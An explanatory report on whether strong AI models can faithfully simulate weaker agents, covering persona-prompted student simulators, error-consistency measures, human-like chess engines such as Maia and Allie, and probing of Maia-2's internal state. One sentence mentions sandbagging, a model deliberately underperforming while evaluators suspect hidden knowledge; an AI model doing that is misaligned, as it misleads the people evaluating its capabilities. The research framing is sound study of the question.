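# Can stronger AI models faithfully simulate weaker agents and less knowledgeable people?

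## What would count as a faithful simulation of a weaker agent?

A language model is a program that produces text, and the strongest ones now outperform most people at many tasks. Researchers and companies also use them to act as people who know less than the model does. Models play schoolchildren so that test writers can see which questions are hard before any child takes the test. They also play first-time users of a product, survey respondents, weak chess players, and the human raters whose judgements developers use to train other models. In this report, the "target" is the weaker agent or less knowledgeable person being simulated. Can a model behave as its target would, and how could anyone check?

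The simplest method is a persona prompt, which describes a person and asks the model to answer as that person. In *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, Balog and Bakken (2026) asked six models to answer a reading test as a typical Norwegian fifth-grader, ten or eleven years old, who may not always answer correctly. The models got between 95.6% and 98.5% of the questions right, compared with 69% for real pupils in grades 4 to 6.

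A simulation can easily match fifth-graders' average score while having very little else in common with them. Balog and Bakken randomly changed correct answers from two of the models to wrong ones until the average score was within about a tenth of a percentage point of the children's. The simulated pupils still mostly struggled with different questions than the children did. The rank correlation between the two difficulty orderings was below 0.1 for both models, compared with 0.85 between two separate groups of real pupils.

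### How a model produces an answer

Given some text, a language model computes a probability for every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next. *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks* (2020) gives the example of "The food was", after which a model could put high probability on "delicious", "expensive" and "bland". To write, a program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. Two runs on the same question can therefore end in different answers, so we should compare the model's distribution over answers with a person, who might also answer differently on another day.

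Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026) discuss a third-grade maths question in *HACHIMI-II*. Two towns are 300 metres apart. A student walks from one to the other at 10 metres per minute and back at 15. What is the average speed? The round trip is 600 metres and takes 30 + 20 = 50 minutes, so the answer is 12 metres per minute. The tempting mistake is to average the two speeds and get 12.5. Suppose that a pupil would answer 12 six times out of ten and 12.5 the other four, and that a model has learned exactly these probabilities.

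Whether the model then behaves like the pupil depends on the sampling temperature, a setting that sharpens or flattens the distribution before the program draws an answer. At temperature T, the program raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. At T = 1 the probabilities stay the same, and the model gives the wrong answer 40% of the time. At T = 0.5 the share of wrong answers falls to 31%, and at T = 0.1 to under 2%. At T = 0 the program always takes the most probable answer, so the simulated pupil never gives the wrong one, even though the model itself hasn't changed.

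The kind of model used for the simulation also matters. Developers first train a model only to predict text, which produces a base model. They then usually train it further to be a helpful and correct assistant, which makes it a post-trained model. The chatbots most people use are post-trained.

### Five things a simulation can match

A simulation can match its target in five ways: it can get the same average score, fail the same items, give the same wrong answers, respond the same way to hints, time pressure and teaching, or actually lack the same knowledge.

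Take a test of ten questions on which the target fails four and the simulator also fails four. The averages agree perfectly. If the simulator's errors are independent of the target's, it has a 0.4 chance of failing any given question, so it shares 4 × 0.4 = 1.6 of the target's failures on average. A faithful simulation shares all four. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, turned this comparison into a measure called error consistency. It starts from the share of questions on which both are right or both are wrong, and corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce. For two independent test-takers with accuracies p₁ and p₂, that chance agreement is

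expected = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

which is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52 in the example. Error consistency is then

κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

It equals 1 if all four failures coincide, about 0.58 if three do, and 0 on average if the errors are independent. Geirhos and his co-authors applied it to image recognition and found that neural networks agreed with one another more than people did, but the networks' agreement with people was close to chance on two of three kinds of image.

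Expecting a simulator to match all four of a real child's failures is too strict, because the child would probably not fail exactly the same questions on a second sitting. If the failures were pure lapses, equally likely on every question, even a perfect simulator would share only 1.6 of them on average. The fair ceiling is how well the target agrees with itself on a retest or, if there is no retest, how well two groups of similar people agree with each other, as in the 0.85 above.

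Error consistency ignores what the wrong answer was. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) point out in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that two test-takers who give different wrong answers to every question score a perfect 1. Their measure counts agreement on the answer given, and uses the whole probability distribution where one is available. The difference matters a lot to a teacher, because a pupil who answers 12.5 has a specific misconception about averages, while one who answers 40 has some other problem.

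All of this can come from a single sitting. Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models*, distinguish simulating performance, a snapshot of what a learner gets right and wrong, from simulating learning, in which the learner's state changes with instruction. The prompts in *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026) provide a small test of simulated learning. The model receives a problem, a wrong answer to treat as its own and a teacher's comment, and must then answer again. A pupil who averaged the two speeds and got 12.5 might reconsider when the teacher asks how long each leg of the walk took. A comment unrelated to the mistake should not change the pupil's answer. If the model still switches to the correct answer, 12, after an unrelated comment, the likely cause is knowledge leakage, meaning that the answer reflects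 knowledge the model has and the pupil could not have.

A simulation might pass all of these tests while the knowledge remains inside the model. Geirhos and his co-authors illustrate the general point with Quicksort and Mergesort, two sorting algorithms that always produce the same output by different procedures. Similar errors are necessary for a similar strategy but do not prove one. Detecting the knowledge requires looking inside the model. *Playing Dumb* (2026) does this for a chess model that takes a skill level as an input. It uses linear probes, simple classifiers that test whether a piece of information can be read from a model's internal activations. The same question of whether knowledge is missing or withheld arises when evaluators suspect a model of sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming.

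It seems reasonable to call a simulation faithful if it matches the target's score, failed items, kinds of error and response to new information. Whether the simulating model actually lacks the knowledge that the target lacks is a separate question. Not every use requires all four matches. A realistic response to teaching is necessary for trying out a tutoring program but not for writing a test.

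Tone of voice is not on the list, although casual readers notice it first. In *When a Kindergartener Solves Calculus*, Sarapat, Ruangtanusak and colleagues (2026) gave three small reasoning models roles ranging from kindergartener to university teacher. A judge model scored how well the language suited the role, and the scores ranged from 1.2 to 1.5 out of 2. The models still correctly answered 81% to 90% of the questions that were above the level of their role.

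### Why one might expect success, and under what conditions

There is a good theoretical argument that a strong model could match a weak target's behaviour. Training a base model means adjusting it to lower its prediction loss, the average of −log q, where q is the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next. Write p for the true distribution of what the target writes. The expected loss then splits into two parts, by a standard identity that *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023) sets out:

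expected loss = H(p) + KL(p‖q)

H(p) is the entropy, which measures how unpredictable the target is and is the lowest loss any model can reach. KL(p‖q) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. It is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. The loss is therefore lowest when the model reproduces the target's distribution, including the target's errors.

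For the pupil who answers 12 six times in ten, a model with the right probabilities has an expected loss of 0.97 bits, which is the entropy of the pupil's answers. A model that puts 95% on 12, the correct answer, is better at maths but has a higher expected loss of 1.77 bits. Training on enough of this pupil's answers would lower that 95% towards 60%.

Being capable doesn't count against a model in this argument. It should even help, because, as Jiang and colleagues argue, a model must know the correct solution to judge where a particular learner will depart from it. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence for this. It measured how well models predict the responses of 208,021 participants in psychological experiments. In the Qwen family, where it compared generations, newer base models did better than older ones.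 But the argument gives no reason to expect the knowledge itself to be absent, since a base model has to predict textbooks as well as homework.

The argument also describes an ideal predictor of the target, which an actual model and prompt approximate only under certain conditions. One condition is enough data from the target. The loss is an average over all the training text, so if struggling twelve-year-olds wrote very little of it, a model can predict them badly with little effect on its loss. More of the right data seems to help. Binz and colleagues found that Centaur, a model fine-tuned on records of human experiments, predicted people better even on tasks outside its training set, by 0.28 standard deviations.

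The prompt also has to identify the target. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, describe a base model as a mixture of personas. Its prediction averages over everyone who might have written the text so far, weighted by how probable each of them is. A prompt that gives only a few traits leaves a vast number of people in the mixture. In the experiments of Binz and colleagues, adding a participant's age, gender, education and similar details improved or worsened the fit to that person's responses by at most 0.02 standard deviations. If each test question is put in a fresh run, the model may in effect simulate a different pupil each time, and the combined answers then do not show any one pupil's pattern of gaps.

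A faithful simulation also has to sample from the model's distribution instead of taking its top answer. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict moves in online chess games between players below a set rating (a number for playing strength). The models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at around 1500 when the temperature was close to zero, which makes a model nearly always choose its most likely move. This works as a kind of majority vote. Weak players blunder in different ways, so their most common move is often better than the move any one of them would choose. Zhang and colleagues also proved that, in their idealised setting, sampling at the original temperature, which leaves the learned distribution unchanged, can never beat the best player in the data.

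Finally, the model must not later be trained to give correct answers, because that training rewards answering 12 every time, whatever the pupil would answer. Binz and colleagues found that post-trained models predicted people worse than their base models in almost every comparison. The average effects were small, 0.11 standard deviations for instruction-tuned models and 0.14 for reasoning models, but in the Qwen family the gap grew from 0.02 to 0.16 over four generations. Greater determinism does not fully explain the gap, since the post-trained models' single most probable response also matched people less well. *SimBench* (2025) reports that base models reproduce human answers best where people disagree, while instruction-tuned models do best where people agree. Post-trained models may still hold information about the range of human answers, since *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) cites earlier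 evidence that models can describe a distribution of opinions more accurately than they can produce it by sampling.

A one-line persona prompt to a commercial chatbot violates at least two of these conditions, because the description is thin and the model is post-trained. Yuan and colleagues use the term "competence paradox" for the tension in asking a broadly capable model to behave like a learner with partial knowledge. People have a related difficulty, the curse of knowledge, when they try to judge something as a less knowledgeable person would.

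### Four ways of producing weakness

One can handicap a strong system, for instance by cutting short a chess engine's search or limiting what a model can remember. Balog and Bakken limited memory by letting a model note down at most four facts from a text, deleting the text, and having the model answer questions from its notes. For Llama-3.3-70B, this reduced the gap between the model's average score and real pupils' from 28 percentage points to 4. The rank correlation between question difficulty for the model and for the pupils rose only from 0.18 to 0.30. Such a handicap is effective at lowering the score, but there is no particular reason to expect it to produce the same errors the target makes.

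Imitation of recorded behaviour starts from those errors, because a developer trains a model on what the target actually did. Sometimes the developer adds skill conditioning, where a skill level such as a chess rating is an input that changes the model's behaviour without changing its weights. Imitation is the method closest to the prediction-loss argument, and it requires the same data.

Persona prompting needs no data, but it often has little effect. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025), GPT-4.1 scored 0.904 on SAT maths questions without a persona and 0.905 when prompted to act as a weak student. Prompting can also make a model perform worse than the student it is simulating. *StudentSim* (2026) describes some prompted simulators that miss problems the student would have solved and others that solve problems beyond the student's level.

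Jiang and colleagues instead ask the model to predict, in the third person, what a described pupil will do, and then to write an answer within the limits of that prediction. On the speed question, their system answered 12.5, while all three role-playing baselines answered 12. The real pupil got the question wrong, but the data don't include the pupil's answer. Across a set of third-grade maths questions, the system and the real pupil were both right or both wrong in 75% of cases, against 53% for role-play with the same description. But the pupils and the system each got about 83% of the questions right, so the agreement expected by chance is already 72%, and κ is only about 0.12. The system matches the class average almost exactly but is much worse at predicting which questions each pupil will get wrong.

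The remaining way is to use a model that lacks the knowledge, either because it was trained to unlearn it or because it never had it. Only this approach aims directly at the absence of knowledge. *Take Out Your Calculators* (Acquaye, Huang and colleagues, 2026) had ten models role-play pupils of four ability levels on 631 questions from the US national maths assessment, and found that the mathematically weaker Gemma models predicted the questions' real difficulty better than stronger Llama and Qwen models did. Low ability cannot be the whole explanation, because Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.1-8B solved nearly the same share of the questions when answering as themselves (83% and 81%), yet their simulated success rates on the eighth-grade questions correlated with those of real pupils at 0.72 and 0.44.

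## How do chess engines play at a chosen human level?

The classroom studies used at most a few hundred test questions and labeled ability only roughly. Chess offers far more data and a numerical scale for skill, which is why *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) uses it to study how a program can act like someone weaker. Computers have played better than any human since about 2005, so the simulator's ability does not limit which human skill levels it can imitate. People played more than a billion games online in 2019 alone, and the sites record every position, every move and the time the player spent on it.

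A player's level is a single number, the Elo rating. When one player's rating is d points above the other's, the system predicts that the higher-rated player will score, counting a draw as half a win,

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

per game. A lead of 200 points gives 0.76. Nearly all the human games in this section come from Lichess, a free site whose rating system descends from Elo's. The mean rating there was 1525 in 2020, with 5% of players below 1000 and 10% above 2000.

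An engine, or chess-playing program, can also compute how good each move was. Engines express their evaluations in centipawns, traditionally hundredths of a pawn. The Stockfish documentation now defines an advantage of 100 centipawns as a 50% chance of winning against an equally strong opponent. Subtracting the value of the move played from the value of the best move gives the size of the mistake. Researchers can therefore compare how often, where and how badly a simulated player and a real one err.

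### Weakening a strong engine

Stockfish, one of the strongest engines, chooses a move by searching. It tries its own moves, the opponent's replies, its answers to those replies and so on. It evaluates the positions it reaches and picks the move that leads to the best one if the opponent also plays well.

Stockfish has two settings for weaker play. According to its *UCI & Commands* page, lowering the Skill Level below its maximum of 20 makes the engine keep a list of several good moves and sometimes play one that isn't the best, with a probability that depends on the level. The other setting, UCI_Elo, accepts a target rating between 1320 and 3190. According to a 2019 developer's note reproduced in NCM's *Dev Builds » 20190714-1247*, Stockfish converts this rating into a matching Skill Level, so both settings use the same mechanism.

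Stockfish's developers calibrated its UCI_Elo scale in games with two minutes per side plus one second per move, and anchored it to CCRL 40/4, a rating list for chess programs rather than people. According to the Stockfish documentation, ratings based on different reference players are not comparable. Setting the engine to 1500 therefore doesn't guarantee an even game against a person with a Lichess rating of 1500.

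Even with a perfect scale, the mistakes would not look human. Klein (2022), in *Neural Networks for Chess*, describes a related method in which the engine subtracts a handicap from the value of its best move and looks for a move worth about that much. In his example, a pawn attacks White's bishop, and any human player would move the bishop away. The engine Fruit values the retreat at 0 and the next-best move, which abandons the bishop, at about −1.5 pawns. With a handicap of two pawns, the engine can choose to abandon the bishop. Klein complains that engines weakened in this way often give up a piece early and then play like a grandmaster.

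Programmers have tried to forbid the silliest errors one by one. In *Skill levels*, a forum thread by Koziol and Ajedrecista, Koziol recalls writing an elaborate function to decide which moves his engine would overlook. The function needed special rules against blundering while in check or when recapturing a piece, and it still produced unrealistic moves at about 1600 Elo. I think this happens because the engine's errors don't depend on what is hard for people to see. A person who loses a bishop has usually missed something, such as a pin or a long combination, whereas the weakened engine has already computed the reply that wins the bishop.

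An engine can also be weakened by limiting how far ahead it searches, since people can't look very far ahead either. When McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg tested fifteen versions of Stockfish with different depth limits, the limit changed how well the engine played but didn't bring its choices closer to those of any particular group of people. The versions' move-matching accuracy, the share of positions in which the program's preferred move is the one the human played, ranged from 33% to 41%. Every version matched strong players better than weak ones, and the strongest version available was usually the best predictor of even a fairly weak player's moves.

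The same researchers tried Leela, an engine whose neural network learns by playing against itself. Earlier snapshots of the network play worse, so they can serve as a series of weaker opponents. The snapshot that best matched human play chose the same move as the human 46% of the time, but no snapshot was a distinctly better match for players at one particular level. One matched 40% of moves by players rated 1100, 1500 or 1900.

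### Learning from recorded games

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg then trained a similar network, Maia, to predict the next move in human games. They trained nine versions, for ratings from 1100 to 1900 in steps of 100, each on 12 million games between players in its range. They tested the versions on other games, leaving out the opening moves, which many players know by heart, and moves made with under 30 seconds left on the clock.

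Maia matched 46% to 53% of players' moves, depending on which copy predicted which players. Each copy did best at or slightly above the level it had learned from, but the copies trained on 1100-rated and 1900-rated players still chose the same move in 65% of positions. The 1900 copy matched 46% of the moves of 1100-rated players. That was only four or five percentage points less than the copies trained near that level, and about ten points more than the best Stockfish version. So most of Maia's advantage over Stockfish came from learning how people in general play, and a smaller part came from learning how people play at a particular level.

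Maia plays without searching. Its network takes the board and the last six moves by each side as input and outputs a probability for every possible next move in a single pass. When McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg added a small search of ten simulated continuations, its accuracy at predicting human moves fell by 5 to 10 percentage points. Search steers a program away from moves the opponent can answer well, but amateurs often play those moves.

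Maia's nine separate networks can predict odd patterns of improvement, such as players rated 1300 finding the right move, players rated 1400 missing it, and players rated 1500 finding it again. *Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) replaced the nine with one network that takes both players' ratings as inputs. In a random sample of positions, the predicted probability of the correct move rose at every step up in skill in 27% of positions for Maia-2, compared with 1% for the original Maia. Maia-2 was also somewhat more accurate at predicting players' moves, averaging 53.3% across three skill groups, compared with 51.4% for the best single Maia network.

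Maia-2 treats a player's rating as one of eleven categories. *Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) describes Allie, a model trained on 91 million games that uses a continuous scale instead. Allie learns one vector for a very weak player, rated 500, and one for a very strong player, rated 3000, and blends them in proportion to the rating. For a rating of 1500, it uses 60% of the weak vector and 40% of the strong one. Allie processes a game much as a language model processes text, with moves in place of words. It also predicts how long a person would think and whether they would resign. Its resignation rule was triggered in 86% of the positions in which a human player resigned, and in 0.1% of the others.

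Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026, *Chessformer*) built Maia-3, the latest model in the Maia series, around the geometry of the board. It treats each of the 64 squares as a unit and learns how the squares relate to one another in a given position. On 884,049 positions from Lichess games, it matched 57.1% of the players' moves, compared with 52.0% for Maia-2, 51.6% for Maia and 55.7% for Allie, which has more than four times as many parameters. GPT-3.5, a general language model not designed for chess, reached 53.7%. Some of the gain over Maia-2 probably comes from the seven previous positions, which Maia-3 sees and Maia-2 does not. Monroe and colleagues found that this history helped substantially.

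### Why no model can match every move

A model that scores 57.1% may still be right about how often people choose each move, because players at the same level choose different moves in the same position. Suppose that in some position 60% of players at a given level choose one move, and 10% choose each of four others. A model that knows these figures exactly can still name the next player's move only 60% of the time. The highest possible accuracy is the share of players who choose the most popular move, averaged over all positions. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) points out that even the same player doesn't always make the same choice in the same position.

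Nobody knows exactly where that ceiling is. Measuring it would require seeing many players, or the same player many times, in each position, but most middlegame positions occur only once in the records. The missing 43% therefore includes both the model's errors and real human variation, in unknown proportions.

Move-matching accuracy also ignores all of a model's probabilities except the largest. Perplexity depends on the probability the model gave to the move actually played, and lower is better. A model that always splits its probability equally among N moves, one of which the human plays, has a perplexity of N. Tang and colleagues compared Maia and Maia-2 on 110 players and found almost the same accuracy (51.3% and 51.5%), but Maia-2 had a lower perplexity (4.5, against 5.5 for Maia), so it was the better model of the players' whole range of choices.

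Some of the variation that looks random depends on the clock, which the Maia models don't receive as an input. Their training data also excludes positions after a player first drops below 30 seconds. Dziwniel and Lu (2026), in *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess*, trained two otherwise nearly identical models, one of which received the remaining time, the time control and the pace of recent moves. This information improved accuracy by only 0.73 percentage points overall, but by 2.45 points when the player had less than 5% of the starting time left.

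The effect on the quality of play was more striking. The average human move lost 60 centipawns when time was plentiful and 136 in severe time trouble. The model without a clock played slightly too badly in the first case and too well in the second, by about 15 centipawns per move, as expected of a model that has learned an average of calm and hurried play. In severe time trouble, people blundered on 11.6% of moves, the model with a clock on 11.4%, and the model without one on 9.5%.

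Dziwniel and Lu also ran their clock-aware model on the same positions with its input changed to indicate plenty of time. Its blunder rate dropped to 9.0%, which is good evidence that the model responds to the clock itself, not just to the kinds of position in which players tend to be short of time. A larger version beat Maia-3 by 0.4 points on the type of position Maia-3 was built for and by 4.9 points in severe time trouble.

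### Playing whole games at the right strength

Predicting single moves and playing a whole game at the right level are different tasks. Zhang and colleagues tested whole-game play by putting versions of Allie on Lichess, along with a version of Maia that used whichever of its nine networks was closest to the opponent's rating. The programs played 7,483 games against 2,412 people. Each player had only a few minutes per game.

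A well-calibrated program should score about 50% against everyone, because it adjusts to each opponent. To measure how far a program falls short, Zhang and colleagues grouped the human opponents into bands 200 rating points wide. Within each band they worked out the program's performance rating, the rating that its results would imply. The skill calibration error for a band B is then

SCE(B) = |program's performance rating in B − average rating of the humans in B|

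If a program plays opponents with an average rating of 1500 and scores as well as a 1600 player would, its error in that band is 100 points. The table gives the average and largest errors across bands and the performance ratings at the two ends of the scale.

| Program | Average error | Largest error | Performance against 1100-rated players | Performance against 2500-rated players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
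| Maia, nearest network | 146 | 336 | 1251 | 2138 |
| Allie, no search | 127 | 351 | 1134 | 2136 |
| Allie, always the most probable move at level 2500 | 328 | 677 | 1799 | 2260 |
| Allie, same search on every move | 80 | 166 | 1180 | 2318 |
| Allie, adaptive search | 49 | 95 | 1196 | 2528 |

Without search, both Maia and Allie played more than 350 points below the level of opponents rated 2500, who are better than 99.6% of the people on Lichess. An obvious explanation for Maia's shortfall is that none of its networks trained on games by players above the 1900 band. That doesn't explain Allie's shortfall, because its training games covered the higher levels and it received the opponent's rating as its target.

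One cause is random sampling. Allie without search samples each move from its predicted probabilities, so it occasionally plays a bad one. If a program makes a losing mistake on 2% of its moves, it has a 55% chance of making at least one in a 40-move game. Such mistakes hardly affect move-matching accuracy, but strong opponents punish them. Always choosing the most probable move should remove most of them, and it raised Allie's performance against these opponents from 2136 to 2260.

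That still leaves a gap of 240 points, probably because strong players calculate the consequences of a move before they play it. A network without search has to estimate those consequences in one pass, and the estimate fails where the exact sequence of moves matters. Even amateurs calculate a little. Klein played the weakest Maia and found most of its moves plausible, until it did not respond to a simple checkmate threat that he thought most amateurs would have spotted.

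With adaptive search, the chess engine Allie explores more continuations in positions where a person would think longer. It predicts how many seconds the person would take and multiplies that by a constant to set the number of continuations. This averages 50 continuations per move, the same as in a version that searches equally on every move, but Allie performed 210 points higher with adaptive search against 2500-rated players.

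Search had made Maia less accurate, but Allie's overall accuracy rose from 55.7% to 55.9% with adaptive search, and the gain came from players rated 2300 and above. The kind of search may explain the difference. Dziwniel and Lu describe Allie's as KL-regularised, meaning it penalises moving too far from the predicted human probabilities. Against 1100-rated players, at the bottom of the scale, Allie was about 30 points too strong without search and nearly 100 points too strong with adaptive search.

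One measure can also change greatly while the other barely changes. Adaptive search raised Allie's performance against the strongest players by nearly 400 points but changed its overall move-matching accuracy by only 0.2. Conversely, a crudely weakened Stockfish, tuned separately for each band of opponents, could have a calibration error of zero and still play unlike a human, for example by giving away bishops for no reason.

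### How an imitator can outplay the people it learned from

Klein reported in 2022 that the Maia trained on 1100-rated players had a Lichess rating of 1487 in fast games. In Allie's study, Maia performed at 1251 against opponents rated 1100. Both figures are well above 1100, though they needn't agree because they come from games against different opponents.

Maia always plays the move it predicts is most likely, so it acts like the majority vote described earlier. If 60% of players find the best move in a position and the rest split among four others, Maia plays the best move every time.

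*Transcendence*, by Zhang and colleagues (a different group from Allie's developers), proves that a model trained on a set of players can't outperform the best of them by plain sampling from the move probabilities it learned. The proof assumes that each player is equally likely to have supplied the move in any position and that the model has unlimited data. The model then learns the average of the players' move probabilities. If it samples from that average, its expected result is the average of the players' results, which can't exceed the best player's result.

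Choosing the most probable move isn't bound by the limit, because it doesn't average the players' results. Suppose there are two players and two equally common kinds of position, each with ten legal moves, one of which is best. The first player always finds the best move in one kind and moves at random in the other, and the second player does the reverse. Each finds the best move 55% of the time. In every position, the average of their probabilities is 55% for the best move and 5% for each of the others. Sampling from this average finds the best move 55% of the time, no better than either player, while choosing the most probable move finds the best move every time.

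In the *Transcendence* experiment, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and 1300 reached about 1500 when they played nearly deterministically. A third model, trained on players rated up to 1500, did not exceed that rating. Most of the improvement came from a small number of positions. For the 1000 model, playing this way raised the estimated chance of winning by about two percentage points per move on average, and by more than five in some positions.

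Zhang and colleagues suggest that the 1500 model failed because better players' errors are less varied. In common positions, moves in the games limited to 1500 were indeed less diverse than moves in the games limited to 1000. A player rated 1000 may resemble a 1500 player with random errors added, and a majority vote removes random errors but not mistakes that most of the players make. So an imitator that always picks the move it considers most likely keeps the errors its targets share and drops those that vary from player to player, including many of the blunders that distinguish beginners from stronger players.

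Engines are usually scored on how often they match human moves, but this can favor an engine that plays too well for its usual purpose, which is to be an opponent of the right strength. In the 60% example, an engine that always chooses the popular move plays too well but matches the next player 60% of the time, while one that samples from exactly the right probabilities matches only 40% of the time (0.6² + 4 × 0.1²). Choosing the most likely move is best for predicting a move, but an opponent of the right strength should sample. Allie without search sampled its moves, and its results against 1100-rated players were the closest in the table.

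Sampling doesn't remove every source of excess strength. Dziwniel and Lu's experiment showed that a model with no clock will keep playing too well in time trouble.

### How faithful the engines are

The imitation engines match human players best in overall strength. Adaptive Allie stays within 100 rating points of its opponents at every level tested from 1100 to 2500. With a 100-point gap, the higher-rated player is expected to score 64%.

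Maia networks also reproduce some of the pattern of human errors. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg sorted human moves by how much they reduced the player's chance of winning. Nearly every Maia network predicted the moves better than every Leela network, however bad the moves were, including outright blunders. But accuracy fell for all models as the human move got worse, so they are least reliable on the moves that distinguish a weak player from a strong one. The results with the clock are encouraging because they show a model matching the frequency of blunders and adjusting it as conditions change, though that is easier than predicting which blunder a player will make.

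The work described so far models a typical player at a given level. Modelling an individual used to require about 5,000 of their games, which would take around 1,000 hours to play, and fewer than 1% of Lichess players have played that many. Tang and colleagues reduced this to 20 games with Maia4All. They first adapted Maia-2 to a varied set of players with long game histories, learning a vector of numbers for each. For a new player, a second network finds which of these players have the most similar style and blends their vectors into a starting point, which the system then adjusts to fit the 20 games.

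Accuracy on the new players' later moves rose from 51.5% for Maia-2 to 53.2%. Adjusting Maia-2 directly on the same 20 games reached only 51.9%. Adapting it first to the players with long records raised this to 52.5%, and starting from the most similar players added the remaining 0.7 points. The matching network could also identify a player among 1,100 candidates with 89% accuracy, given about 20 games. Individual style is evidently real and easy to detect over hundreds of moves. But while these engines simulate a typical 1500-rated player well, adapting them to a particular person improves their accuracy in predicting each move by less than two percentage points.

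None of these experiments tested simulated learning. Maia-2's smoother progression from level to level comes from comparing people with different ratings, so it doesn't show how one player would change after a lesson on pins. The moves also don't show whether a model set to a rating of 1100 still has the knowledge it would use at 1900.

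## When a model plays weakly, is the knowledge missing or unused?

When Maia-2 is set to a low rating, it often leaves a piece where the opponent can take it, in positions where it would save the piece at a high rating. The weights are the same at both ratings, so they must contain whatever the better move requires. But the network chooses its move from an internal state, a list of numbers that it computes afresh for each position and rating. At a low rating, the threat to the piece may be missing from that state, or it may be recorded there but have too little influence on the move.

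Jiao, Eilender and colleagues tested these two explanations in *Playing Dumb*. They collected positions in which Maia-2 picks a poor move at low ratings but the best move from some higher rating upward. They kept the 1,147,280 positions in which Maia-2 blunders at the lowest rating, meaning its move reduces the player's estimated chance of winning by more than ten percentage points. They then changed only the rating, leaving the positions and the network's weights fixed.

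A program labelled the positions for 172 chess concepts, all of them facts about the current board. Most concern a single square, such as whether the opponent attacks the player's piece on e4 more times than the player defends it. Others include forks, pins and having two bishops. In 93.6% of the positions, the high-rating move deals with at least one concept that the low-rating move does not.

### Reading concepts from the internal state

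Jiao and colleagues summarised Maia-2's state as 1,024 numbers, z₁ to z₁₀₂₄, after each of its two main processing stages. A linear probe gives each number a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

p(concept present) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), where s = w₁z₁ + … + w₁₀₂₄z₁₀₂₄ + b

If s is 1.5, the probe gives a probability of 82%. Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b to fit a set of labelled positions, without changing Maia-2. A separate set of positions then shows how often the probe is right.

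A low rating does not appear to remove the concepts from the state, because probes detected them almost equally well at every rating. Jiao and colleagues trained a separate probe for every concept, rating level and stage, on equal numbers of positions with and without the concept. Average accuracy was about 96% after both stages. For a typical concept, the standard deviation of accuracy across the eleven rating levels was 0.57 percentage points.

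Each rating might still store the concepts in its own way, and training a new probe for each rating would hide that. So the researchers also applied each probe to states from the other ratings without retraining it. Even the probes trained on the highest rating were correct about 93% of the time on states from the lowest. The state shifts a little with the rating, but a probe trained at one rating largely works at the others.

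Maia-2's design explains some of this stability. The network first processes the board without the rating. The rating later changes how features of the position influence one another, and the network adds the result to the information it already has. If the resulting state still accurately encodes where the pieces are, a probe would be able to recover many of the 172 concepts at any rating.

A probe may also compute some of the answer itself. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) raises this doubt about probes that find the right sum when the model gets it wrong, since the probe may be reading the two numbers and adding them. Hewitt and Liang introduced one check in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), which is to train the same kind of probe on random labels. Any success on those must come from the probe. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026)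 defines a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones.

Another check is to probe an untrained network. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained a small language model on the written moves of 16 million Lichess games. A probe of its internal state distinguished players rated below 1550 from those above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy. The same kind of probe reached 69.3% on an untrained network with random weights.

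Jiao and colleagues report neither check. The omission matters less for their comparison between ratings, because they used the same kind of probe on the same positions at each rating. But without the checks, we can't tell whether Maia-2 itself computes that a piece is in danger or only encodes the board, from which the probe computes the danger.

Earlier probes by Tang and colleagues suggest that some knowledge does fade at low ratings. They found that Stockfish's evaluation of a position became easier to read from Maia-2's state as the rating rose. Simple facts, such as whether the player can capture the queen, were equally readable at every level. A low rating therefore seems to weaken the state's record of who is winning but not its record of simple facts about the board. Neither set of probes tested planning several moves ahead, which is where networks without search fall short of strong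 players.

### Recovering the better move

A probe shows that information is readable, but Maia-2 might not use it at any rating. To test whether a low-rating state could support a better move, Jiao and colleagues retrained only the output layer, which turns the 1,024 numbers into a score for each move. This layer holds 8.2% of the network's parameters and doesn't receive the rating. They trained a separate copy for each of the 71 concepts that had enough suitable positions, using the best move as the right answer. On new positions, accuracy in the lowest rating band rose from 14.4% to 82.8%.

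They also tried changing the state directly, with a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that rewrites a set of activations as a much longer list of features, almost all of them zero for any one position, and then reconstructs the original numbers from that list. Its training minimises

loss = (reconstruction error)² + λ × (number of non-zero features)

where λ sets the penalty for using more features. Because only a few features can be active at once, individual features often come to stand for something recognisable. In Maia-2, the autoencoder turned 1,024 numbers into 16,384 features. The researchers found the features that best separated positions with a given concept from positions without it, and multiplied those features by between 2 and 20. They then converted the list back into activations and let Maia-2 choose a move. As a comparison, they did the same with randomly chosen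 features.

The table shows how often each version found the best move.

| Rating setting | Original Maia-2 | Random features amplified | Relevant features amplified | Output layer retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1200 | 14.4% | 16.3% | 42.7% | 82.8% |
| 1200–1399 | 44.3% | 45.6% | 57.3% | 85.4% |
| 1400–1599 | 62.1% | 62.9% | 69.8% | 87.0% |
| 1600–1799 | 77.9% | 78.1% | 81.9% | 88.3% |
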